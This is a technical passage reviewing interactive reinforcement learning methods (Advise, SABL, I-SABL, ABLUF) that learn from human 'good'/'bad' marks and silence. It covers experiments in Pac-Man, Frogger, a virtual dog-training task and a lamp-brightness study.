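Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in the five-by-five Pac-Man game and in a four-by-four version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. This version has two moving cars and two water hazards. The frog can move in four directions or stay still. It gains 500 points for crossing, loses 500 for being run over or jumping into the water, and loses 1 for each time step.

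A person first labelled the best move in every state by hand. A program then used those labels to act as the teacher. It marked each action with probability L, and each mark was correct with probability C. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods from Knox and Stone's work: action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. They added each of the four methods to the same Bayesian Q-learning agent, which also played without a teacher as a baseline. They plotted learning curves averaged over 500 runs of 300 games each.

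The table shows the total reward over the 300 games, with its standard deviation. Griffith and colleagues express this reward as a share of the maximum possible reward, relative to the baseline. A score of 0 therefore means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better without one.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
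|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 ± 0.11 | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.47 ± 0.30 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
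| | Frogger | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |

The L and C values in the published table's "reduced consistency" and "reduced frequency" columns are swapped from those in the paper's text. The version above follows the column names, which fit the paper's discussion of the results.

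Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons, including both games with ideal feedback. In Frogger with reduced consistency, it scored slightly below action biasing, but the difference was much smaller than the spread of the results. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, it scored more clearly below both action biasing and reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives the teacher too much influence, but that the marks here were frequent enough for the extra push towards the goal to help. Moderate feedback is probably the closest of the four conditions to a real teacher, who would make some mistakes and leave some actions unmarked.

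Advise scored close to zero when C was 0.55, but there was little to learn from that teacher. Each "good" multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and the teacher's errors cancel most of the marks. On average, it takes about 40 such marks to shift the log odds as far as one mark from a teacher with C = 0.8. In Advise's favour, the bad feedback did it almost no harm, while all three other methods fell well below the baseline in Pac-Man.

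The comparison gave Advise an advantage because it had the true value of C in each condition, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for ideal feedback and kept those settings throughout. They argue that knowing C would not have helped them set the other methods' constants. To see how much the settings mattered, they tried action biasing with each mark worth 0, 500 or 1,000 points. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points helped when feedback was moderate but made the agent perform far worse than the baseline when C was 0.55. The best setting at that level was zero, which ignores the teacher. Retuning can therefore improve action biasing, but the designer has to know how good the feedback is.

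Reward shaping also caused the kind of loops that Knox and Stone had found. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in a loop if a mark was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near and forced it to leave.

A further test used a six-by-six Frogger board with four cars and 33,360 states, too many to label by hand. Griffith and colleagues therefore trained the baseline agent 500 times, for 50,000 games each, and took the highest-valued move in each state as correct. They then ran each method 160 times with moderate feedback, again for 50,000 games. Advise still learned faster than the baseline, while the other three methods made almost no difference.

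The other three methods failed here because the teacher's influence faded too early. In each, that influence rises with every mark and shrinks over time at a rate Griffith and colleagues had chosen for the small board, but the agent needs far longer to learn the large one. A slower rate would probably have helped. The test shows that these methods need retuning when the task grows, while C does not because it describes only the teacher.

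The reviewers found both games very simple. Griffith and colleagues answered that they chose the games to study how the method responds to different parameters and kinds of feedback. One reviewer also wanted to see feedback on fewer than 1% of actions. The lowest rate tested was 10%, twice the rate at which COBOT's users responded.

Another reviewer doubted that the gains justified so much feedback, since a teacher who knows the best move in every state could demonstrate the task instead. Griffith and colleagues replied that critique can be easier to give than a complete, optimal demonstration, and that people may know what to do in only some states. Erskine and colleagues also list the amount of feedback as one of three limitations of Advise, along with the need to know C in advance and the restriction to one teacher.

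### Misjudging the teacher

With a real person, the designer has to estimate C. The effect of a wrong estimate depends mainly on whether it falls on the same side of 0.5 as the true value. Using the earlier net counts of +2, 0 and −1, different estimates give these feedback policies:

| Estimate of C | Left (+2) | Up (0) | Right (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.928 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
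| 0.55 | 0.451 | 0.302 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 0.790 |

For any estimate above 0.5, C / (1 − C) is greater than 1, so the agent always ranks the action with the highest net count first. Changing the estimate within that range affects only how confident the agent is, and so how quickly it acts on the marks. Below 0.5, the order reverses because the agent treats every "good" as evidence against an action, so it moves towards the ghost.

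Griffith and colleagues tested estimates of C above 0.5 by giving the agent moderate feedback with a true C of 0.8 and setting the estimate to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. With 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than without a teacher. The overestimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They warn that overestimating C can still lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, because one mistaken label can then determine which action the agent chooses.

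Griffith and colleagues gave different advice based on this result in two versions of the paper. In the full version, they recommend the closest possible overestimate of C, in line with a reviewer's suggestion to err upwards. In the shorter version, they call the benefit of overestimating slight and recommend an estimate as close to the true value as possible.

Later results favour the second recommendation. Erskine and colleagues fixed the estimate of the teacher's consistency at 0.8 in a similar Pac-Man game and set the true value to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent did poorly whenever the two values differed, including at 0.6, where both were above 0.5.

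Overestimating C can do damage before the teacher's errors average out. With a true C of 0.6, there is a 35% chance that at least two of the first three marks on a correct action will be "bad". An agent that assumes C = 0.8 then divides the odds for that action by at least 4, although a single net "bad" mark from this teacher justifies dividing them by only 1.5. In the long run, "good" marks will outnumber "bad" ones on the correct action, but they may accumulate slowly because the agent may rarely choose that action and receives marks only on actions it takes.

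The consequences are worse when the true C is below 0.5 and the estimate is above it. This could happen if someone swapped the two buttons, if a teacher deliberately misled the agent, or if late marks regularly landed on the next action. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 but only 20% of the marks are correct. After 20 marks on the best action, its expected net count is −12, and at that count the agent divides the action's odds by nearly 17 million. Incorrect actions receive "good" marks 80% of the time, which encourages the agent to repeat them.

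More feedback makes this error worse, and only the environment reward can counteract it. Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man, with the estimate of C fixed at 0.8 and a teacher who marked one action in five, and found that an incorrect value severely harmed performance. When the agent instead estimated C as it learned, a teacher who was right 20% of the time helped it about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent could reverse the marks.

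### Praise that a teacher later withdraws

One reviewer asked how Advise would handle teachers who deliberately change their feedback as the learner improves, since expert trainers are likely to teach this way. Animal trainers often use successive approximation, in which they reward a poor attempt because it is an improvement, then stop rewarding it once the animal can do better. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer might first reward it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it.

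Griffith and colleagues replied that the early marks would guide the agent's exploration towards the relevant part of the task. There, the agent would also learn from the environment reward, so it would behave correctly once the teacher stopped giving feedback.

Advise avoids part of the problem by keeping separate counts for each state. Walking towards the chain from across the cage is still correct after the rat has learned to pull it, so the early praise does no harm. The conflict remains when the rat is beside the chain and can touch it or pull it.

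Suppose the trainer has praised touching ten times and now responds only to pulling. Advise ignores silence, so the count for touching stays at +10. At C = 0.8, the feedback policy favours touching over pulling by about a million to one. Pulling would need ten approvals to become equally likely, and the agent has little reason to try it.

The environment reward can correct this only if the task has one and the agent pulls the chain often enough to learn the value of doing so. Otherwise, the trainer would have to know how Advise works and label touching as "bad" ten times to cancel the earlier praise.

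The same feature helps when a teacher stops praising an action because the agent has mastered it. As in TAMER, the agent does not rate the action lower when the praise stops.

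## Feedback that depends on the teacher's habits: SABL and I-SABL

Advise learns nothing from actions that get no feedback, so if a teacher praises correct actions and ignores wrong ones, the agent learns nothing from most of its mistakes. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) treats a lack of feedback as evidence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced SABL along with I-SABL (inferring SABL), which estimates the teacher's habits during training. The later journal version by Loftin and colleagues adds the full derivation and more studies of how people teach.

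### A two-step model of the teacher

SABL assumes that a teacher responds to an action in two steps. The teacher first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the error rate. The teacher then either gives feedback on the action or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ after an action judged correct and μ⁻ after an action judged incorrect. These two probabilities describe the teaching strategy.

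Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives the chance of each response:

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| "Bad" | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The probability of silence has two terms because the teacher may say nothing after judging an action either correct or incorrect. If the action was correct, for example, a silent teacher may have recognised it as correct or mistaken it for an error.

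Like Advise, SABL assumes that each state has one correct action, and it starts by giving every action the same probability of being correct. After each response, it multiplies the probability of the action the agent took by the entry in the "correct" column. It multiplies the probability of every other action by the entry in the "incorrect" column, because if one of those is the correct action, the agent's choice was wrong. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The next time the agent is in that state, it takes the most probable action.

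Dividing the "correct" column by the "incorrect" one gives the likelihood ratio for each response. A "good" multiplies the odds that the action is correct by (1 − ε)/ε, and a "bad" divides them by the same number. Both μ⁺ and μ⁻ cancel out in these ratios, so the teacher's strategy affects only how silence is interpreted.

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the two entries for silence are also equal, so silence does not change the odds. Each action's weight is then ((1 − ε)/ε)^Δ, where Δ is its net label count. This is the Advise feedback policy with C = 1 − ε and L = 1 − μ. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL as closely related to Advise, with extra parameters for how often a teacher gives each kind of label. Unlike Advise, SABL does not use environment reward.

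### What a silence is worth

Suppose a teacher misjudges 5% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those judged correct, and stays silent after 90% of those judged incorrect. The probability of silence is then:

after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

after an incorrect action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

One silence therefore divides the odds that the action was correct by 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. An explicit "bad" divides them by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Two silences in a row lower the odds more than one "bad" does, because 6 × 6 is greater than 19.

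The cartoon dog that chases rats illustrates the difference this makes. It can run up, right, down or left, and it has to learn the correct move separately for each of the 12 points where a rat can appear. Suppose a rat comes from the left and the dog tries three moves, one each time the rat returns to that point:

| What happens | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any response | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
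| Dog runs up; silence | 5% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Dog runs right; silence | 7% | 7% | 43% | 43% |
| Dog runs left; "good" | 1% | 1% | 5% | 93% |

An agent that ignored silence would still give each of the four moves a probability of 25% after the first two attempts, and would have no reason to stop running up. After the "good", it would give left a probability of 86%.

A teacher who did the reverse would stay silent after 90% of apparently correct moves and 10% of apparently incorrect ones. Each silence would then multiply the odds by 6, and the dog would be right to repeat its first move.

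The effect of silence depends on the ratio of the two silence rates. A teacher with μ⁺ = 0.05 and μ⁻ = 0.45 stays silent half as often as the teacher above, but each silence still divides the odds by about 6. If μ⁻ is twice μ⁺, a silence divides the odds by less than 2. If μ⁺ is 0, every silence must follow an action that the teacher judged incorrect, so it counts as much as an explicit "bad".

### How I-SABL infers the strategy

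A designer rarely knows a teacher's μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. If the agent knew which actions were correct, it could estimate μ⁺ and μ⁻ by counting how often the teacher stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions. But the agent needs these values to learn from the teacher's silences which actions are correct.

I-SABL handles this circularity with expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating the two unknowns. The designer still has to supply the error rate ε. After each response from the teacher, the agent does the following:

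1. It picks a policy at random as a first guess at what the teacher wants.
2. It assumes that this guess is right, which labels every past action as correct or incorrect. For each possible pair of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1, it calculates how probable the teacher's responses would have been. Strategies that explain the responses better get more weight.
3. It takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for silence under each strategy and averages these using the weights. The result, s, is negative if silence seems to mean disapproval and positive if it seems to mean approval.
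4. It scores every action in every state and makes the highest-scoring action in each state its new guess:

   score = Δ × ln((1 − ε)/ε) + (number of silences) × s

5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new guess until the policy stops changing.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the score applies the same reasoning as SABL, with an estimated value for silence instead of a fixed one. Scoring states separately also keeps the calculation manageable. With 12 states and four moves, there are nearly 17 million possible policies, but the agent calculates only 48 scores each time it reaches step 4.

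Suppose the current guess implies that the dog has made ten correct moves, which drew nine "good" marks and one silence, and ten incorrect moves, which drew one "bad" mark and nine silences. Strategies with a low μ⁺ and a high μ⁻ fit this best. With ε = 0.05, a silence then divides the odds that a move was correct by about 5, slightly less than 6, because the dog also gives some weight to less lopsided strategies. It can interpret silence this way even in a state where the teacher has never marked anything.

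The method needs some explicit marks. If the teacher has responded only with silence, the history fits both a teacher who ignores mistakes and one who ignores successes. The method then treats silence as approval if its first guess at the correct behavior includes the move the dog made, and as disapproval if it doesn't. Either interpretation reinforces the first guess. Explicit marks resolve the ambiguity because they mean the same thing under every teacher strategy.

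### How people use silence

SABL is useful only if teachers leave correct and incorrect moves unmarked at different rates. To check whether they do, Loftin and colleagues measured both rates for each teacher. They called a session balanced if the teacher marked more than half of both kinds of move, and inactive if the teacher marked less than half of both. In a reward-focused session, the teacher marked more than half of the correct moves but less than half of the incorrect ones. A punishment-focused session was the reverse.

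The researchers ran two studies with volunteers recruited from a university and from online dog-training groups, then further studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The table covers both volunteer studies and the first three Mechanical Turk studies.

| Strategy | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Mechanical Turk (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
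| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The 2014 paper describes the volunteer figures as numbers of participants, but the journal version corrects them to numbers of sessions. Only about 100 volunteers completed any training, and many trained several dogs.

Experience training real dogs probably explains part of the gap. In the first volunteer study, people with more of this experience were significantly more likely to teach by reward alone. Only four participants in the second study had none, and 75% of its sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44% in the first.

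Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Learning Something from Nothing* that pay could also have influenced how the workers taught, since they earned a bonus if the agent learned at least 90% of the task. The Mechanical Turk figures leave out sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task, which may have removed some of the least active teachers.

The agent's appearance made little difference. Most workers who taught a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog still gave balanced feedback. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% for a silent dog. Loftin and colleagues conclude that the cry encouraged people to avoid punishment, but the differences were not statistically significant.

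The "balanced" category also includes some teachers whose silences are informative. For example, a teacher who marks 95% of apparently correct moves and 55% of apparently incorrect ones counts as balanced, but with a 5% error rate, each silence divides the odds that the move was correct by about 6. The table therefore understates how many teachers SABL could help.

Teachers had very different habits in another task. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. Of 307 training sessions, 249 were inactive and 42 were punishment-focused. The dog often did the right thing without any feedback, so people watched quietly and sometimes stepped in when it went wrong. A designer who built in the reward-focused strategy from the volunteer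 studies would have misread most of these teachers.

Teachers made few errors in the rat task. The average error rate was 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in the first Mechanical Turk study, which correspond to C values of about 0.92 and 0.97. One volunteer reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing. These rates cover only marked actions, so they leave out cases where a reward-focused teacher mistakes a correct move for a wrong one and stays silent. People would also probably make more mistakes in a harder task, because it is easy to see whether a dog has run towards a rat.

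### Tests with people

Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two agents that treat feedback as numerical reward. Both count a "good" as +1 and a "bad" as −1, keep an average for each move in each state, and choose the move with the highest average. M−0 ignores silence, as TAMER does, while M+0 includes it in the average as a zero, as COBOT did.

Volunteers taught the dog until they thought it had learned the task or would not improve further. In the first study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the correct move for all 12 rat positions in 53% of SABL sessions, 17% of M−0 sessions and 19% of M+0 sessions. SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to learn three quarters of the positions, and to learn all of them.

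This result supports treating marks as labels, but it isn't evidence about the value of silence, because the SABL agent had μ⁺ and μ⁻ both set to 0.1 and so ignored silence, just as M−0 did. Its advantage must come from how it handled the marks. One difference is that an average, like TAMER's predicted mark, does not reflect how many marks went into it. Another is that the numerical agents added up all the marks a person gave to one move, while SABL counted only the last. Loftin and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

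The second study did test the value of silence by comparing I-SABL with the same SABL agent. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two were about equally fast at learning half and three quarters of the positions, and I-SABL did better only towards the end. This fits how it works, since the agent needs enough marks to estimate the teacher's strategy before silence can help.

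SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the larger share of dog trainers, who gave fewer marks and so left the agent less to learn from. The performance of a method that ignores silence can therefore depend on who teaches it. The numerical agents would probably have done worse with these teachers too, but the second study did not include those agents, so there is no direct comparison between them and I-SABL with human teachers.

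In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) had 40 students teach a system how bright they wanted a lamp to be for reading, watching videos and talking. I-SABL needed an average of 8.2 attempts per situation, while an agent that treated feedback as numerical reward needed 14.7. But the numerical agent was also built to keep trying other brightness levels, which may have slowed it down.

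### Assuming the wrong strategy

Loftin and colleagues used a simulated teacher and a 15 by 15 grid to test tasks in which, unlike in the rat task, actions have later consequences. The teacher trained the agent to reach one of 48 possible goals and, in some cases, to avoid one or both of two types of obstacle. That gave 48 × 4 = 192 possible tasks. The agent had a list of all of them and used a planning algorithm to find the best policy for each.

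The agent then used the teacher's responses to infer which task was correct. A "good" made a policy on the list more likely if that policy would have made the same move as the agent. One response could therefore provide evidence about the whole route, including squares the agent had never visited.

The teacher followed one of three strategies: balanced (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.1), reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) or punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1). I-SABL considered only these three, so it could update a probability for each of the 576 combinations of task and strategy without expectation maximisation. The error rate was 0.05, and every agent was given this value.

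The table shows the average number of steps, with the 95% confidence interval, before the correct policy became the agent's most likely one. The number in brackets is how many explicit marks the teacher had given by then.

| Agent | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 ± 11.7 (39.1) | 68.7 ± 20.5 (54.1) | 76.2 ± 25.4 (14.8) |
| SABL assuming balanced | 46.7 ± 9.3 (40.5) | 152.8 ± 27.9 (71.4) | 190.9 ± 27.3 (37.4) |
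| SABL assuming reward-focused | 67.3 ± 21.1 (60.0) | 65.0 ± 23.8 (50.8) | Failed in most runs |
| SABL assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 ± 20.6 (58.1) | Failed in most runs | 51.3 ± 17.9 (11.1) |

SABL failed in most runs when it assumed the opposite of the teacher's real strategy. Suppose that in the rat task the teacher is reward-focused, but the agent assumes the teacher is punishment-focused. When the dog runs the wrong way, the teacher says nothing 86% of the time. The agent treats this silence as approval and multiplies the odds that the move is correct by about 6, raising them from 1:3 to about 2:1. The dog repeats the move, and after three silences the odds are about 77:1. A rare "bad" divides them by 19, which still leaves the wrong move well ahead.

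The teacher is waiting to praise a correct move, but the agent interprets the silence as approval and keeps repeating its mistake. More training makes the problem worse because each new silence reinforces that mistake.

The reverse mistake keeps the agent from settling on any move. If a punishment-focused teacher silently accepts a correct move, an agent that assumes a reward-focused teacher treats the silence as disapproval and soon tries something else. It abandons wrong moves even faster because the teacher usually marks those "bad". With four possible moves and the same settings, the agent would choose the correct one only about 39% of the time, however long the training lasted.

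An agent that assumed a balanced strategy ignored silence and learned only from explicit feedback. It always found the correct policy but took two to four times as long as an agent with the right assumption about the teacher. Advise would interpret the responses the same way, which makes it a reasonable choice when a designer knows nothing about the teacher. With a balanced teacher, any assumption worked reasonably well because the teacher was silent only about 10% of the time.

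I-SABL learned almost as fast as the agent with the right assumption for two of the three teachers. It was slower with the punishment-focused teacher, although the confidence intervals overlapped. That teacher had to give very few marks, because the agent learned to take silence as approval and made fewer mistakes.

These results come from favourable conditions for I-SABL. The simulated teacher matched I-SABL's model of a teacher exactly, used one of the three strategies on the agent's list, and never switched strategies. Loftin and colleagues note that they did not test how a higher error rate would affect the comparison. More mistakes could make the strategy harder to estimate, but knowing the strategy could help the agent recover from mistakes.

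### Teachers who change strategy

SABL and I-SABL assume that a teacher follows one strategy throughout training. To check this, Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each volunteer session. In the first study, the strategy stayed the same in 122 of 144 sessions. The most common change, from reward-focused to balanced, occurred in 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. These teachers may have started to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly getting things right.

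Other changes are harder to detect this way. One volunteer rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them, and ignored mistakes throughout. Silence from this teacher initially suggests a mistake, but later it is much weaker evidence of one.

An agent that keeps treating silence as disapproval can unlearn a correct move. With the reward-focused settings above, nine silences can cancel five "good" marks. COBOT had a similar problem when praise faded. I-SABL can partly adjust, because silences after well-established moves raise its estimate of μ⁺. But it fits a single strategy to the whole history, so it averages the teacher's early and late habits. Loftin and colleagues suggested extending the model to include changes of strategy but did not build that version.

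Changes were much more common in the task with commands. Peng and colleagues found that 26 of the 30 workers changed strategy at least once, either during a task or between tasks. When workers trained the same task more than once, 71% of the changes were to mostly silent teaching. Most workers who stopped punishing did so after the dog had carried out the command. Peng and colleagues think these workers had stopped teaching and were checking what the dog had learned.

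Such a silence is deliberate, but it is not a judgment of any particular action. *Teaching is a Process*, a framework for human teaching of robots (2026), likewise treats watching without intervening as a teacher's choice, made to encourage independence or to test what the robot has learned. SABL has no separate category for this kind of silence, so it interprets every silence as a response to an action that the teacher judged correct or incorrect.

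Some recent work still ignores silence. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), a study of robots that learn from good-or-bad labels, treats skipped labels as randomly missing data. This assumption is easier to justify when people label recorded clips one at a time, as in that study, than when a teacher watches an agent learn.

### Late marks and nearly correct actions

SABL also assumes that each mark refers to the latest action. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot handle late marks and suggest spreading each mark over several recent actions, as TAMER does.

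The problem may have affected the task with commands. The dog learned 78% of the tasks when it took small, quick steps and 91% to 93% in the other conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues suggest that people sometimes punished the same mistake twice. The dog planned a new move after the first "bad", and the second "bad" arrived before it could carry out that move. The dog then counted the second "bad" against the new plan and could return to its original mistake.

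The assumption that only one action is correct causes difficulties when several actions are almost equally good. The lamp experiment by He and colleagues centres on this problem. The lamp had ten brightness levels, and people could easily be happy with a level next to their favourite. If someone whose favourite is 55% approves of 44%, I-SABL treats the approval as equally strong evidence against 55% and 99%.

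ABLUF instead assumes that the teacher becomes gradually less likely to say "good" as the action gets further from their favourite. If the teacher approves of 44%, the agent therefore considers 55% more likely to be the favourite than 99%. The agent also learns how quickly approval falls with distance.

| Method | Average attempts per situation |
|---|---|
| ABLUF | 6.0 |
| People choosing the level directly | 7.9 |
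| I-SABL | 8.2 |
| Numerical reward | 14.7 |

ABLUF also beat I-SABL when 40 people trained a dog to choose between six neighbouring positions along an edge. Both experiments suited ABLUF, because the actions had a natural order and neighbouring ones were similar. The original rat task has no such order, since running up is no closer to running left than running down is. Still, these results are good evidence that I-SABL's right-or-wrong model is too strict for tasks where near misses are common.

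Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019) later relaxed the model in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*. Their version, Advantage-SABL, keeps μ⁺, μ⁻ and ε but no longer divides actions into one correct action and several incorrect ones. It compares each action's Q-value with the average for all actions available in the same state. The further the action's Q-value is above that average, the more likely the teacher is to judge the action correct, up to a maximum probability of 1 − ε.

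In the earlier Pac-Man state, the average is about 172. Left and up are both more than 330 points above it, and under the model, a teacher would praise them almost equally often. The average weights every available action equally, so unlike the standard in COACH, it does not rise as the agent improves.

The 2019 system also does not need a list of every possible task in advance. In the 15-by-15 grid, an agent could learn only the 192 tasks on its list, so a teacher could not have taught it to avoid one particular square. The 2019 system learns a separate cost for each square from the teacher's demonstrations and marks, so it can represent many more goals. However, its designer has to choose μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, whereas I-SABL estimates them from the teacher's responses.

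## Tests of Advise with human teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated teachers, which made mistakes at random and at a rate the agent knew. People's mistakes may not be random, and the agent may not know their rate. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) compared agents trained on marks from 26 volunteers with agents trained on marks from a simulated teacher. The volunteers' marks were more useful, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

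### Marking videos of Pac-Man

The volunteers came from a university campus. They first played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched five-minute videos of games that the researchers had played until they won or died. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, while the volunteer pressed "c" for a correct action, pressed "b" for a bad one or did nothing. The pause removed most of the doubt about which action a key press referred to.

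Every volunteer went through the same stages:

1. They marked a practice video, which the researchers left out of the results.
2. They marked one video on each of two boards, Board 2 and Board 3, with no instructions about silence.
3. The researchers told them that the study was really about silence. They told 13 volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.
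4. They marked the same two videos again, with left and right reversed so that the games looked new.

To keep the two groups similar, the researchers assigned people according to how well they had played, how much feedback they had given in practice and how positive it was.

The researchers then trained Q-learning agents on each set of marks, with all the marks available before the first game. They used the Advise formula that allows several correct actions in a state. They set C to 0.7 because they assumed that people are often wrong but still useful. They did not report how often the volunteers' marks were right. With C at 0.7, an action with one "good" has a 0.7 probability of being correct, an action with one "bad" has 0.3, and an unmarked action has 0.5.

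The simulated teacher marked the same videos using one policy that always won, which the researchers had obtained by Q-learning. It marked an action "good" if the policy would have taken it and "bad" if not, but did not mark actions it had not encountered during its own training.

The table shows the average score per game over 1,000 games, with 95% confidence intervals. The agents eventually learned both boards even without a teacher, so a higher average mostly means faster learning.

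| Source of the marks | Board 2 | Board 3 | Training runs per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 ± 2.3 | 354 ± 7.2 | 100 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 ± 2.0 | 372 ± 5.3 | 100 |
| People, neutral instructions | 462 ± 1.1 | 413 ± 4.0 | 780 |
| People told silence meant "good" | 447 ± 1.8 | 371 ± 5.3 | 390 |
| People told silence meant "bad" | 459 ± 1.8 | 410 ± 5.6 | 390 |

The simulated teacher added 18 points on each board. People with neutral instructions added 36 points on Board 2 and 59 on Board 3.

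Board 3 was harder because taking the centre pellet too early gave an agent an immediate reward but sometimes let the ghost corner it. Some agents learned this behaviour late in training and did not settle on a good policy until about game 750.

The confidence intervals are too narrow for a claim about people in general. They are calculated as if every training run were a separate observation, but the 780 runs with neutral instructions used marks from only 26 people, with 30 runs each. In the worst case, where all the variation between runs comes from differences between teachers, a rough calculation from the published standard deviations widens the intervals for neutral instructions to about ±6 on Board 2 and ±23 on Board 3. People still come out ahead of the simulated teacher with these wider intervals.

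The simulated teacher's results have a similar weakness, which this check cannot address. All 100 of its runs on each board relied on a single winning policy, and a different one might have produced more useful marks.

### Why people beat a teacher that always wins

Cederborg and colleagues found that the simulated teacher had often marked good moves as bad because its policy followed one way of winning and the moves belonged to another. It marked moves correctly when only one made sense, such as when Pac-Man had a single escape from the ghost. Human teachers could recognise and approve of several ways of winning.

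Suppose that Pac-Man can go round a wall on the left or the right, that both routes are equally good, and that a third move leads into a dead end. The video shows Pac-Man going right. The simulated teacher's policy goes left, so it marks the move "bad", while a person marks it "good". With C at 0.7, the marks alone would lead the agent to choose as follows:

| Move | After the simulated teacher's "bad" | After the person's "good" |
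|---|---|---|
| Right (in the video) | 23% | 41% |
| Left (not in the video) | 38% | 29% |
| Dead end (not in the video) | 38% | 29% |

The simulated teacher's mark makes the teacher's preferred route and the dead end more likely by the same amount. Under the formula, mistaken disapproval also does more harm than missing praise. An unmarked action starts at 0.5 and no probability can exceed 1, so praise can at most double an action's weight relative to an unmarked one. Five "bad" marks reduce an action's weight to about one thirty-fifth of an unmarked one's.

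Griffith and colleagues had subtracted points from equally good moves until only one was best, so that the simulated teacher's policy agreed with the game's score. On Cederborg and colleagues' boards the two could disagree, so even a teacher that never contradicted itself made systematic errors.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) say that the result was a surprise and that people might instead have guided the agent towards policies that are easier to learn. Cederborg also worked on this follow-up.

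Ten graduate students marked an agent's moves on two small grids, each with two equally short routes to a goal. On one grid the routes looked identical, and no student preferred either. On the other, one route ran alongside pits. Six students said they preferred the safer route and four had no preference, so some people favour one good policy over another when the risks differ.

Sahni and colleagues then compared simulated teachers on the grid with pits. Agents learned more slowly from a teacher that approved every optimal move than from one that insisted on a single route. They learned fastest when the teacher insisted on the safe route. Even when the teacher insisted on the risky route, the agent's average score became statistically indistinguishable from the best possible by game 109, compared with game 177 when the teacher approved both routes. A teacher that accepts only one route leaves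 the agent less to explore. On a larger grid with wide corridors and many optimal policies, however, agents learned most slowly from the teacher that marked moves along only one path.

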